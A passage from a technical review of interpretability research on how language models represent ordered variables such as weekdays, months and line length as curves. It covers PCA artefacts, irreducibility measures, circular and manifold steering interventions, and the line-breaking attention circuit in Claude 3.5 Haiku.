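An arch or a rippled curve in a PCA plot shows that the values are in order and that neighbouring values have similar activations. This rules out a straight line and a set of unrelated directions, but many other arrangements remain possible.

Similarity between neighbours is still a fact about the model. PCA depends only on the inner products between the centred points, so the waves must come from them. Karkada and colleagues trace the waves for months and years to the statistics of language, using the same mathematics that explains phantom oscillations. On their account, the waves result from what the model has learned about time.

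Not every ordered variable produces a clean curve. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar (2026) examined bracket depth, indentation, position in a table and the size of numbers in two Gemma 2 models and Qwen3-4B. They found one-dimensional curves when the model could compute the value locally from token identity. When it had to combine information from several positions or extract meaning, the representations had more dimensions or no coherent shape. Removing a curve's subspace lowered probe accuracy far more than removing random directions did. This is good evidence that the subspace contains the variable, but it doesn't establish the shape of the variable's representation.

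The turning point of an arch can also show where the representation changes fastest. If the activations change mostly within a short range of values, the turning point tends to move into that range. A turning point in the middle of an evenly spaced range does not need this explanation, because the second component of an ordinary random walk also turns halfway along.

In *From Neurons to Neutrons*, Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024) trained small networks to predict properties of atomic nuclei from the numbers of protons and neutrons. The learned vectors for these numbers formed a helix, and the paper gives two arguments that it is not a phantom. The first is that a few principal components preserved most of the network's accuracy. This shows that the components carry useful information, but the waves of any smooth, ordered path would too. The second is that the plots had a richer structure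 than phantom waves, including a split between even and odd proton numbers. This is more convincing, because smoothness would make the vector for 50 more similar to the vector for 51 than to the one for 52, while an even-odd split has the opposite effect.

### Averages and gaps

Class means can form a smooth curve even if no individual activation lies on it. Suppose a model represents the years of a century only as early, middle or late, with three directions A, B and C, and that it classifies the same year differently in different contexts. Let t run from 0 to 1 over the century, and let the shares of the three categories be (1 − t)², 2t(1 − t) and t². The class mean is then

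(1 − t)² A + 2t(1 − t) B + t² C,

which is a smooth arc from A to C that bends toward B. If the three directions are unit vectors at right angles, the mean for the middle of the century is 0.61 from the nearest actual activation. A plot of the means would show a continuous timeline, although the model has only three categories.

Averaging also hides scatter. The random error of a mean shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so 10,000 examples reduce it to a hundredth of the scatter of single activations. Seven neatly arranged means can therefore come from clouds of activations that overlap almost completely. We expect some scatter under the additive model, because other concepts contribute to every activation. Scatter within the curve's few dimensions is more serious, because it limits how well anything that reads those dimensions can distinguish neighbouring values.

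Continuity is hard to establish from only a few values, since a smooth curve can pass through any seven points. Engels and colleagues tested continuity for weekdays by giving Mistral 7B phrases of the form "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday". They projected the layer 30 activations onto the first two principal components for the plain weekdays. The very early version of each day lay closer to the previous day, and the very late version lay closer to the next. They report similar results for "morning" and "evening".

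This is decent evidence that the model places intermediate times in the right order, especially because the new phrases weren't used to choose the plane. But the test relies on only a few phrases and a visual judgement. It also doesn't distinguish an arc from a set of straight chords. On a circle of radius 1, the midpoint of the chord between two adjacent weekdays is 0.90 from the centre, compared with 1 for any point on the arc. A model that blended separate representations of Monday and Tuesday would therefore give almost the same plot.

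### Is the shape really two simpler features?

Even a genuine two-dimensional pattern may consist of two unrelated one-dimensional features, which is why Engels and colleagues require a feature to be irreducible. Let f be the feature's coordinates on the inputs where it is active. Apply a rotation R and a constant shift c, then split the result into two parts:

(a, b) = Rf + c.

The feature is reducible if some choice of R and c makes the distribution of a and b either separable or a mixture. It is separable if the two parts are statistically independent:

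p(a, b) = p(a) p(b).

Latitude and longitude are their example of two properties that often occur together but may still be independent. The distribution is a mixture if

p(a, b) = w p(a) δ(b) + (1 − w) p(a, b), with 0 < w < 1.

In a mixture, a share w of the inputs uses only the dimensions of a, so b is exactly zero for those inputs, which is written δ(b). The p(a, b) on the right is the distribution of the remaining inputs, which must not overlap with the first part. A set of dog breeds with a separate direction for each breed is an example of a mixture.

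Real data rarely meet these conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues defined two indices that measure how close a feature comes to meeting them. The separability index is

S(f) = min I(a; b), over all rotations,

where the mutual information I measures how much knowing one part tells us about the other. A value near zero means that some rotation makes the parts almost independent. The mixture index is

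M(f) = max P( |v·f + c| < ε √E[(v·f + c)²] ), over all directions v and constants c.

The mixture index M is the largest fraction of the points that a narrow band can contain. The factor ε, set to 0.1, determines the band's width relative to the typical size of v·f + c. An irreducible feature should have a high separability index S and a low M.

Engels and colleagues calculate both indices only in two dimensions. For S, they try 1,000 angles, and at each one they sort the points into a 40-by-40 grid and estimate the mutual information from the counts. For M, they search for the best band by gradient descent. If a cluster has more than two dimensions, they average each index over the planes formed by consecutive principal components, from the first and second to the fourth and fifth.

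For simple noise-free patterns with equally frequent values, we can work out the indices by hand:

| Pattern in the plane | S, in bits | M |
|---|---|---|
| Seven weekdays on a regular heptagon | 1.95 | 0.29 |
| Seven points with no symmetry | 2.52 | 0.29 or more |
| Four seasons on a square | 0 | 0.50 |
| Round Gaussian cloud | 0 | 0.08 |

Both indices are necessary because the Gaussian cloud has the lowest mixture index but is completely separable. The seasons lie on a perfect ring, yet they can be separated into two independent yes-or-no features. One distinguishes spring and summer from autumn and winter, and the other distinguishes summer and autumn from winter and spring. Seven points with no symmetry have a higher separability index than the weekday ring, so irreducibility is not a test for rings or curves.

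The result also depends on the data. If texts mentioned summer much more often than the other seasons, the two seasonal features would no longer be independent. The calculation is done only on planes, so it can't assess the whole of a curve that bends through six dimensions. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that the definitions are purely statistical and that the indices give only a "possibly subjective" degree of reducibility.

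### A working list of checks

Each of these checks rules out a different alternative explanation:

1. Shuffle the labels and repeat the entire analysis. A flexible method can find some order in almost anything, and shuffling shows how much. If there are only a few values, a researcher can try every order, as David and Fomin (2026), in *Context Is King*, did with all 5,040 orders of the weekdays. But rotating or reversing a ring doesn't change it, so seven days have only 360 distinct circular orders, and the p-value can't fall below 0.003. Four seasons have three circular orders, so the lowest possible p-value is 0.33. *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026) uses an additional control for measures that compare several conditions. It shuffles the dimensions of the activations separately for each condition, which destroys the geometric relations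 between conditions. A random walk would pass both tests, because they only rule out data with no order or no shared geometry.

2. Compare the curve with smooth random curves. This shows which parts of the picture come from smoothness alone. The control should have the same number of values and the same similarity between neighbours. A random walk is one option, and a walk with a constant pull toward the centre is another, since its similarities fall off exponentially with distance. The control must not match the similarities of all pairs, because these determine the entire curve up to a rotation and a shift. *Systematic analysis on the horse-shoe-like effect in PCA plots of scRNA-seq data* gives an example from biology. Simulated data with a simple band structure reproduced the horseshoe pattern that appears in gene-activity data from human embryos.

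3. Test on held-out data, because a linear map fitted to too few examples can produce almost any shape. One way is to find the subspace with half of the texts and plot the class means of the other half in it. It is important to split by text, because neighbouring character counts from the same line share much of their noise, and shared noise can itself look like a smooth path. Another way is to leave out whole values. *Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons* (2026) did this with linear probes for digits, months and size adjectives in Qwen2.5-1.5B. The months fitted a line worst, as one would expect of a cycle. Predicting a missing value is good evidence of smoothness, but a smooth random curve allows it too.

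4. Plot single activations beside the class means, in the same subspace. This reveals clusters and overlap that averaging hides. For a variable with many values, the activations for a value in the middle of the range should lie around their own mean, not in separate groups near the means of other values.

5. Vary the prompts and the token position. A shape may depend on one particular wording or task. David and Fomin averaged over questions, commands and short stories, after telling the models that the days of the week now had a different order. In the 31-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4, the distances between days at the end of the prompt had a rank correlation of 0.87 with the new order and −0.03 with the normal one. At the token for the day itself, the activations still followed the normal order. When the prompt arranged the days in a hierarchy instead, they formed layers by depth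 and the ring disappeared. A 9-billion-parameter Qwen model kept the normal ring despite the new order, so results can also differ between models.

6. Compare rival shapes using the same held-out data and the same number of dimensions. A good fit to a circle means little if an open arc or a set of clusters fits equally well. Since a projection can make an open sequence look closed, it is also worth comparing distances in the full space. In the example with twelve values, this would show immediately that the first and last are not neighbours. David and Fomin also used persistent homology, which found a dominant loop when the prompt described a cycle and none when it described a tree. These comparisons concern only the shape of the representation, and finding out whether the model uses that shape requires interventions.

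## Does the model use the curve?

GPT-2 small represents weekdays and months on clear circles, but it can't do arithmetic with them. When Engels and colleagues asked it 49 questions of the form "Two days from Monday is", it got 8 right, about as many as random guessing would. On 144 similar questions about months, it got 10 right. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B also have circles, but Mistral got 31 of the weekday questions and 125 of the month questions right, and Llama got 29 and 143. A circle in the activations therefore doesn't show that a model can compute with it. To find out whether a model does, researchers have to change the activations and see how the output changes.

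### Three claims that need different evidence

The statement that a model uses a curve combines three claims. The weakest is that the activations contain information about the variable, and a probe that predicts the variable on new inputs is enough to show this. A stronger claim is that the subspace containing the curve affects the output. To test this, researchers remove the part of the activation that lies in the subspace, or replace it with the corresponding part from another input (known as patching), and check whether the output changes as expected. The strongest claim is that the curved shape itself matters. To test this, researchers need to compare points on the curve with points off it in the same subspace, because otherwise something other than the shape could explain the difference.

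Most interventions test only whether the subspace matters. These include steering by release date in Llama 2 7B and intervening on the character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

Michael Hanna and co-workers found that GPT-2 arranges the numbers from 0 to 100 in a U-shape. According to Engels and colleagues, Hanna's group also found that this U-shape was not causal, and they showed it only for one kind of prompt. The shape alone is not strong evidence of a mechanism, because PCA also turns a random walk into a U.

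### Moving a day around the circle

Engels and colleagues tested the circles in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B with what they call a circular intervention. For weekdays, it works like this:

1. Collect the activations at the day's token (such as "Monday") for all 49 prompts, and reduce them to their first five principal components.
2. Train a linear probe P that maps these five components to the point c(α) = (cos(2πα/7), sin(2πα/7)) for day α.
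3. During a run, replace the model's point on the circle with the point for a different day α′.
4. Set everything outside the plane of the circle to its average over all prompts.

The new activation is

x* = x̄ + WᵀP⁺( c(α′) − PWx̄ ),

where x̄ is the average activation, W projects onto the five components, and P⁺ maps a point in the plane back into them. If the prompt asks for two days from Monday and the intervention writes in Friday, the answer should change to Sunday. The word "two" is at a different token, so the intervention leaves it alone.

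Averaging the rest matters because the model may store the day in several places. If the other copies still encoded Monday, they would conflict with the new value. With everything else averaged out, only the two coordinates on the circle carry information about the day.

Engels and colleagues compared the circular intervention with three baselines: replacing the whole activation with the one from a prompt about the new day, replacing only its first five principal components, and replacing the whole activation with the average. They measured the difference between the logits (the scores that the model converts into probabilities) of the original answer and the new one. In the early layers, the circular intervention worked almost as well as replacing the whole activation, especially for weekdays. The effect dropped off around layers 15 to 17, where the model copies the day to the last token.

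This is strong evidence that the plane of the circle affects the answer. The circular intervention also usually did better than replacing all five components, but that comparison is uneven because the five-component baseline left the rest of the activation unchanged, including any other copies of the day.

The result also holds without a probe trained to find a circle in these prompts. Engels and colleagues repeated the experiment at layer 8 of Mistral, using the plane they had found by clustering SAE features. The average logit difference was −2.01, compared with −2.58 for the circular probe (more negative means a stronger effect). When they applied both probes to layer 6, the SAE-based probe still reached −2.32, while the circular probe had almost no effect (0.03).

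None of this tests the shape, because a model that treated the seven points as arbitrary codes in a plane would give the same results. Engels and colleagues came closer to testing the shape by moving the point off the circle. At layer 5 of Mistral, they tried 100 angles and radii from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.1, and recorded which answer scored highest. They concluded that Mistral encodes the day in the angle. So the circular arrangement matters, but a point doesn't have to lie on the circle to produce the right answer.

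If only the angle mattered, a straight path between two days would also pass through the days between them in order. On the flat weekday circle, the line from Monday to Thursday enters Tuesday's sector after 36% of its length, Wednesday's after 50% and Thursday's after 64%. Tuesday and Wednesday would each take up 14% of the line, compared with a third of the arc, so the transition would be abrupt.

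### Steering along a fitted curve

Wurgaft and colleagues saw jumps between non-neighbouring days on straight paths in Llama 3.1 8B, which is worse than an abrupt transition. They intervened at a different place, on the last token at layer 28 of 32, where the model has already largely worked out the answer. They were therefore moving the answer rather than the day in the question.

They used four tasks: adding days, months, letters of the alphabet and years of age. For each task, they fitted one curve to the activations and another to the outputs. To fit the activation curve, they reduced the activations to their first 64 principal components, averaged those with the same correct answer, and drew a cubic spline exactly through the averages. The spline forms a closed loop for days and months and has two ends for letters and ages.

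For the outputs, they recorded the probability of each possible answer, plus one entry for all other tokens. They averaged these distributions in the same way and took the square root of every probability before fitting the second spline. The straight-line distance between two such points is proportional to the Hellinger distance, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are:

d(p, q) = ‖√p − √q‖ / √2.

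The outputs for weekdays also form a loop, because the model puts most of the probability on the correct day and spreads much of the rest over its neighbours.

Wurgaft and colleagues then measured distances in activation space, both along the activation curve and in a straight line, to see whether they matched distances along the output curve.

| Task | Correlation, along the curve | Correlation, straight line |
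|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 |

The high correlations are weak evidence that the curves have similar shapes. If two curves pass through the same values in the same order with roughly equal spacing, distances along both are roughly proportional to the number of steps, whatever their shapes. Even two unrelated random walks would have a correlation close to 1. The straight-line column is more informative. On a flat circle, straight-line distances would have a correlation of about 0.98 with distances along the circle, so the 0.89 for weekdays suggests that Llama's loop bends through additional dimensions. For ages, the curve bends so much that straight-line distance is a poor guide to the difference between two ages.

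For the interventions, they moved the activation from one class mean to another in 50 steps, either along the spline or in a straight line, and averaged the outputs over 16 prompts. They scored each path by how far its outputs strayed from the output curve. For an output p and the nearest distribution q on that curve, the distance is

−log Σ √(pᵢqᵢ),

and the score adds this up along the path. A score of zero would mean that every output looked like one the model produces without intervention.

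| Task | Curved path | Straight path |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

On average, the curved paths scored 2.8 times lower.

They also extended the method to surfaces, giving Llama random walks of 2,048 words over a 5-by-5 grid in which each position stood for an arbitrary noun. The activations formed a bent sheet, and moving along one of its coordinates changed the predicted column but not the row. The arrangement exists only in the prompt, so the model can't have learned it from its training text.

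For the video model of a car in a valley, distances along the two curves had a correlation of 0.996, compared with 0.06 for straight lines. But Wurgaft and colleagues calculated the "output" distribution directly from the activation's distance to the mean activation for each position, which largely guaranteed a match. The video frames are better evidence because the network's own decoder produced them, and they were garbled only on the straight path.

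### From outputs back to activations

Wurgaft and colleagues also ran the experiment in reverse: they chose a path along the output curve and searched for activations that would produce it. The search started with a straight line between the two class means and adjusted ten control points until the model's outputs matched the target. They then measured how closely the resulting path followed the activation curve, which the search had not used.

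For weekdays, the optimised path matched the curve with an R² of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for the straight line. The figures were 0.75 and 0.32 for months, 0.78 and 0.23 for letters, and 0.47 and 0.24 for ages. Matching natural outputs therefore moved the activations toward the natural curve, but the fit was only partial and was weakest for ages.

This is the best evidence in the paper that the link between the two curves isn't an artefact of the steering method, but two constraints on the search made this result more likely. The search could change only the first 32 principal components, which are directions the activations naturally vary in, so it couldn't find solutions outside them. For every task except weekdays, it also included a small penalty that kept the length of each activation close to the lengths at the two ends. A straight line between two points on a circle passes closer to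 the centre, so this penalty by itself favours a path that bends outward, which makes weekdays the cleanest case.

### Does the straight path fail because of the shape?

Moving an activation along a straight line between two points on the curve may produce odd outputs only because the line leaves the region of usual activations. Later layers weren't trained on the points in between, so the odd outputs don't show that the model computes with the curve.

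The contrast that Wurgaft and colleagues observed between the spline and the straight line would appear even if the seven weekdays had seven unrelated directions and formed no circle. A spline drawn through the days in weekly order would still pass through Tuesday and Wednesday on the way from Monday to Thursday, so the outputs would show all four days in order. The straight line would have no component in either middle day's direction, so the outputs would skip both. Useful controls would be a spline through the days in a scrambled order and a path of straight segments from each day to the next.

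They would reply that the reverse search recovered the curve without any information about which activations are usual. This partly answers the objection, but the target outputs passed through Tuesday and Wednesday, so the search would have moved toward those days' activations even if their directions had been unrelated. The main evidence that the directions are related is the similarity between neighbouring days, which can be measured without an intervention.

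Steering along the curve changed only the 64 principal components and kept the rest of the prompt's activation, while straight steering replaced the entire activation. Some of the difference in naturalness could therefore come from discarding the rest of the prompt's activation rather than from the path.

Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026) ran something close to the missing control in *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*. They used the same four tasks and layer, and restricted both the straight path and the spline to the 64 components. The scores below are on a different scale from those above, but lower is again more natural.

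| Task | Straight path | Spline | Pairs for which the target became the top answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.1014 | 0.1011 | 29% |
| Months | 0.1116 | 0.1152 | 100% |
| Letters | 0.0261 | 0.0232 | 42% |
| Ages | 0.1882 | 0.2076 | 100% |

The advantage of the curve almost disappeared. For months and ages, where both methods always reached the target, the straight path was slightly more natural. But these interventions were weak, and even for months and ages the target received only 13% to 14% of the probability at the end of the path. That is hard to reconcile with the clean transitions Wurgaft and colleagues found when they changed the same number of components. Oozeer and colleagues used the instruction-tuned version of the model and about 21 paraphrases of each question, and either difference could matter. Until someone explains the discrepancy, the naturalness scores are weak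 evidence that the shape itself makes the difference.

The objection matters less to someone who only wants to control a model, because a path through the model's usual activations is useful whether or not the model computes with the path's shape.

### Steering a belief about a distribution

Sarfati and colleagues tested steering on the mean that Llama 3.2 1B infers from a long list of normally distributed numbers. This mean has no word of its own, but the model reproduces it in its predictions for the next number. The researchers call the model's implicit estimate a belief.

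In one experiment, activations for a mean of 300 were moved toward those for a mean of 700, with the standard deviation fixed at 100. On the straight path, the mean of the predictions reached 500 as intended, but their spread became much larger. On a spline through the class means, the spread stayed much closer to 100. Similarly, steering along a single probe direction distorted the distribution, while steering along a probe direction that changed gradually with the mean kept the spread steady, at least between 300 and 500.

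This is a better test than the weekday one in one respect, because the output has a second property that should stay constant. An independent reproduction found the same contrast between straight and curved steering, but could not reproduce one of the probing results. Even with the original code, interpolating between the probe vectors for two means matched the vector for a mean in between much less closely than the paper reports.

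The straight path's failure is specific to this model and doesn't follow from the task. The logarithm of a normal density is −(x − μ)²/2σ² plus a constant. With σ fixed, the mean μ affects its shape only through the term μx/σ², so the logits for exact normal distributions would lie on a straight line as μ changes. Averaging the logits for 300 and 700 would give a distribution with mean 500 and the same spread. Apart from a normalisation step, the logits are a linear function of the last layer's activations. The extra spread must therefore come from that step or from where the model's predictions depart from a normal distribution, such as the tails.

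The model can also make broad predictions without intervention. When Sarfati and colleagues switched the mean of the list from 300 to 700 partway through, the model's estimate of the mean adjusted quickly, but its predictions became broader and took about 300 tokens to narrow again. So the model itself moves off the curve that corresponds to a standard deviation of 100 when the evidence changes. The straight path may take it through similar states of uncertainty, although nobody has shown that the activations are the same.

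### Learning the path from data

To fit a spline, a researcher has to group the activations by value and decide whether the curve closes. Oozeer and colleagues avoid both requirements by training an encoder φ, a small network that maps activations to points in a new space, so that the distance between two points matches the Hellinger distance between the model's outputs for the corresponding activations. A small step δ in activation space then has a length of approximately ‖Jδ‖, where J is the matrix of the encoder's derivatives, so a step is longer the more it changes the output. The method steers along the shortest path under this measure. The prompts don't need labels, but the researcher still has to list the possible answers, such as the seven weekdays.

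The learned paths reached the target more often than either of the other two methods, ranking the correct weekday first for 76% of pairs, compared with 29%. Their outputs were also far more natural for weekdays (0.0085) and months (0.0456), but less natural for letters and much less natural for ages (0.5308). As Oozeer and colleagues acknowledge, the learned method replaces all 4,096 entries of the activation, while the other two change only 64 components. The encoders they trained on 64 components had practically no effect. They haven't yet compared the learned path with a straight line through all 4,096 dimensions, so the gain could come mostly from replacing the whole activation rather than from the path's shape.

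*Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method for steering activations along curves when a concept has only two labelled classes, such as answers that do or don't seek power. The method uses kernel PCA, which performs PCA on the activation's entries and their products. Together these form a larger space, where a straight step corresponds to a curved step in the original one. The method maps the activation into the larger space, adds a steering vector, maps the result approximately back, and restores whatever the mapping lost.

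Its advantage over linear steering grew with the curvature on artificial data lying on spheres. Raval and colleagues also report consistent improvements in Llama 3.2 1B and Phi-3.5-mini, which they link to distortion in the models' activations. To measure distortion, they train a second network that compresses the activations. They then divide the length of the shortest path between two points, in the units of the original activations, by the straight-line distance between them in the compressed space, which has its own scale. Because the scales differ, even perfectly flat activations can give a ratio far from 1, so the ratio is poor evidence of curvature.

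Greater flexibility is also risky, because a sufficiently powerful non-linear map can make almost any network appear to implement any algorithm, as Denis Sutter and co-workers showed. Wurgaft and colleagues suggest that fitting a manifold to natural activations helps rule out such degenerate solutions, since the researcher can't then choose the map freely.

### When an intervention creates its own mechanism

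In 2023, Aleksandar Makelov and co-workers showed that patching a subspace can change the output even if the model doesn't normally use that subspace. A two-dimensional example is enough to see how. Let the activation be (a, b), where a encodes the day but no later layer reads it, and b could change the answer but is always zero. Now patch the component along the diagonal, halfway between the two axes. If the new input's value of a is larger by Δ, the patched activation is

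(a + Δ/2, Δ/2).

The intervention copies information about the day into b, which changes the answer. A researcher might conclude that the model represents the day along the diagonal, although the model never used either coordinate in this way. Zhengxuan Wu and co-workers disputed how often this happens in practice.

The circular intervention is less prone to this problem than many others. Its plane lies within the leading principal components, where the activations vary a lot, so it can't include a coordinate that is always zero. Engels and colleagues also trained the probe to predict the day, not to change the output. The risk is greater for methods that search for whichever subspace changes the answer most. The best-known example is distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a rotation of activation space so that patching selected coordinates changes the output as intended.

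A broader worry is that interventions put the network into states it never reaches by itself. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove that patching individual coordinates will eventually do this unless the data form a box aligned with the axes. On a weekday circle of radius 1, for example, taking the first coordinate from Monday and the second from Wednesday gives a point 1.40 from the centre, where no day lies. Grant and colleagues also measured such departures for three common methods: adding the difference between two class means, rebuilding activations with an SAE, and DAS.

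Moving activations outside their natural range can be harmless if the change doesn't affect later layers. It can also activate a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on ordinary inputs. Grant and colleagues built a small network in which adding the difference between two class means changed the decision from B to A. For one of the B inputs, the new decision depended entirely on a unit that never fires on real examples of A, so it didn't show how the network normally recognises A.

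The circular intervention also creates an artificial state, since it combines an ideal point on the circle with an average of everything else. Grant and colleagues propose an extra training term for DAS that keeps the patched activations close to natural ones. In a Llama-based model, it brought them closer without lowering accuracy. Steering along a fitted manifold also aims to keep activations near natural ones. Grant and colleagues caution that this closeness makes hidden pathways less likely but doesn't rule them out.

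Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested how reassuring closeness is. They planted hidden pathways in GPT-2 small, two Pythia models and Qwen2.5-7B, and made sure these stayed inactive on every test prompt. They then ran 1.4 million interventions on two tasks: choosing between "he" and "she", and between singular and plural verbs. They could switch the planted pathways off, so they knew which successful interventions depended on them.

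Distance from the nearest natural activation did not identify these false successes. Each measure's score is how often it ranked a false success as more suspicious than a genuine one, where 0.5 is chance. Distance scored between 0.21 and 0.46 on the pronoun task, so the false successes tended to be closer to natural activations than the genuine ones. It never scored above 0.62 on either task. This weakens the argument that an intervention staying near natural activations must reveal the model's own mechanism.

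The intervention's downstream effects are more revealing. Liu and Chen reran each intervention while keeping every later neuron within its range in natural runs with the same answer, and measured how much of the decision disappeared. This test scored 0.82 to 1.00 when the planted pathway pushed individual neurons out of their usual range, but it was much less reliable when only the combination of neuron values was unusual.

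In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on neurons outside their usual range, which suggests that such hidden pathways are rare in those models. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% on the verb task for a version of DAS that Liu and Chen had deliberately barred from using the directions the model normally uses. Both tasks have only two possible answers, so these rates may not hold for curves. Running the same test on weekday steering would show whether the intermediate answers depend on activity that never occurs in ordinary runs.

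## How does a model compute with curves when it breaks lines?

Steering experiments show how changing an activation affects the output, but not what the network does in between. Gurnee and colleagues traced these intermediate steps for line breaking in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Their main example is the prompt from the first section, where the current line has 42 characters, the limit is 50, and the next word is "aluminum".

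### How the researchers found the circuit

The first attempt used only probes and interventions, and it failed partly because the researchers probed for the wrong variables, as described earlier. They also didn't expect Haiku to represent the line width only at newline tokens, and they started with probes that fit a single straight direction.

Researchers made progress with an attribution graph, a method from *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues) that shows how features excite or inhibit one another on a single prompt. To build the graph, they replace parts of the model with more interpretable components trained to imitate those parts. In the graph for the "aluminum" prompt, features for the position in the line and for the width of the previous line activated features for the distance to the line's end. These distance features, together with features for the planned next word,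 activated features that predict a newline.

The early graphs had a gap, because they took it as given which earlier tokens each attention head attended to. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, showed how to fill it. An attention head computes a query from the activation x at the current token and a key from the activation y at each earlier token. It then gives each earlier token the score

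(W_Q x) · (W_K y),

where W_Q and W_K are the head's query and key matrices. A softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and the head adds a weighted average of information from the earlier tokens to the current position. If x and y are sums of sparse features, the score splits into one term for each pair of features, and the largest terms show what the head matches.

In an attention head that helped detect the end of the line, the top query feature represented a current count of 35 to 50 characters, and the top key feature represented a previous line of 40 to 60 characters. Several such features were often active at once with different strengths, so Gurnee and colleagues suspected that they were pieces of a curve. Kamath and colleagues caution that these pairs of query and key features explain a token's attention score but not why it is higher than other tokens' scores.

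### Counting characters from tokens

Haiku computes the count from the length of each token, which its token embeddings already encode. When Gurnee and colleagues averaged the embeddings for each length from 1 to 14 characters, the averages formed a circle in the first two principal components and oscillated along the third.

A single attention head could add up these lengths exactly. Suppose it gives each token since the last newline a small attention weight a, and the newline gets the rest. If the newline contributes nothing, and every other token contributes its length times a fixed direction d, the output is

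a · (sum of the token lengths) · d.

The line in the "aluminum" prompt reads "element with atomic number 13, also called". Counting spaces, its seven words have 7, 5, 7, 7, 4, 5 and 7 characters, so the output would be 42a · d. But the head's attention weights can't add up to more than 1, so with a = 0.05 it could count at most 20 tokens. The outputs would also lie on a straight ray, so they would lose resolution as described earlier.

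Haiku's heads use a cruder method. Each head attends only to the last newline for the first s tokens of a line, where s differs from head to head, and then spreads its attention over a window of up to r recent tokens. Its output is a rough estimate of the line's length so far, based on an average token length of about four characters. If the head attends only to the newline, the line can't be much longer than s tokens, so the estimate is about 4s characters. If it no longer attends to the newline at all, the line must have at least s + r tokens, so the estimate is about 4(s + r). The head then raises the estimate if the tokens in its window are longer than average and lowers it if they are shorter.

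Gurnee and colleagues describe one head in the first layer in detail. It attends to the newline for about the first four tokens and then to a window of roughly four to eight tokens:

- While it attends to the newline, it writes along the directions for counts of 5 to 20 and against those for 30 to 80.
- When it no longer attends to the newline, it writes a default count of about 40, which corresponds to eight tokens of five characters.
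- If the tokens in its window have fewer than four characters, it favours counts of 10 to 35 over counts above 40. If they have five or more, it does the opposite.
- In between, it blends these outputs in proportion to its attention.

At "called", the example line has about eight tokens, so the head's default guess of 40 characters would be close to the true count of 42. The same head would be far off in a line of 100 characters, where its window no longer reaches back to the newline. Other heads have different values of s and r and cover other parts of the line.

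The perceptron layers also contribute to the count, but Gurnee and colleagues set them aside because the attention heads affect it four times as much.

### Why straight outputs add up to a curve

Each important head in the first layer writes along what looks like a straight ray, but the sum of their outputs is curved. If head h writes along the direction u_h with a strength a_h(n) that depends on the count n, the sum is

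a₁(n) u₁ + a₂(n) u₂ + a₃(n) u₃ + …

The sum follows a curve because the heads respond to different parts of the line of text. If all their strengths rose in fixed proportion to one another, the sum would lie on a straight line, however many directions the heads used.

For example, three heads might write along perpendicular directions. The first head's output rises from 0 to 1 over the first 50 characters, the second's over the next 50, and the third's over the last 50. Their sum then moves from (0, 0, 0) through (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0) to (1, 1, 1). This path has length 3, although its ends are only 1.73 apart. In Haiku, the ranges overlap, which rounds the corners.

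A single attention head can't easily produce such a curve, because its output is a weighted average of linearly transformed inputs. It can pass on curvature already in its inputs but can add little. Heads in the second layer do write curved outputs, because they read the first layer's rough count as well as the token lengths, and use both to make the estimate more precise.

To measure how accurate the count is at each stage, Gurnee and colleagues added up the heads' outputs and took the count whose probe responded most strongly. This gave an R² of 0.93 with the five key heads of the first layer and 0.97 with 11 heads from the first two layers. Neither count is near-perfect, since with the mix of line widths in their dataset, these values correspond to typical errors of about nine and six characters.

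The heads' outputs therefore contain a usable count, but showing that Haiku depends on these particular heads would require removing them.

Haiku seems to measure the width of earlier lines in a similar way, by counting the characters between adjacent newlines. It uses a partly different set of heads for this, probably because the current token is itself a newline, which makes it harder to use the previous newline as a reference point.

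### Comparing the count with the line width

To detect the end of the line, Haiku has to compare the character count at the current token with the line width stored at an earlier newline. Gurnee and colleagues trained 150 probes for line width, like those for character count, and measured the cosine similarity between the two sets. In the residual stream, the probe for each count is most similar to the probe for the equal width, but the similarity reaches only about 0.25.

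They then passed the count probes through the query matrix of a "boundary head" and the width probes through its key matrix. Boundary heads activate the features for an approaching line end. The highest similarity rose to almost 1 and now occurred where the width was slightly larger than the count, so the head attends strongly to the newline shortly before the line is full. A random head from the same layer showed almost no such structure, so not every pair of query and key matrices produces this alignment.

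A flat circle is enough to show how the rotation works. Place counts and widths on the same circle, two degrees apart for each character. Without a rotation, the dot product is largest when the count equals the width, which is too late to break the line. Rotating the counts forward by 16 degrees moves the peak to eight characters before the end, whatever the width. The last column of the table repeats the calculation for the rippled five-dimensional curve from the second section:

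| Characters remaining | Circle, no rotation | Circle, rotated | Rippled curve, rotated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| 8 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 20 | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| 30 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| 50 | −0.17 | 0.10 | −0.03 |

The ripples make the peak narrower, so the head can locate the end of the line more precisely. They also cause weaker peaks at wrong distances, but the softmax largely suppresses these.

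This is better evidence that the shape matters than an intervention on the subspace would be. If counts and widths each occupy about six dimensions, the head's matrices have only 36 numbers to match them with, far too few to pair more than a hundred arbitrary points correctly. The head can keep a constant offset across the whole range only if the two curves have closely related shapes and a linear map can slide one along the other. Bassi and Tomar found that heads in other models differ widely in how much they rearrange such curves. The effects were far stronger for code indentation in Qwen3-4B than in two Gemma models.

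### Why one boundary head isn't enough

A boundary head's response rises and then falls as the end of the line approaches, so two different distances can produce the same output. One head in Haiku gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 characters remaining. Its outputs lie almost on a straight line, so no other direction distinguishes the two cases.

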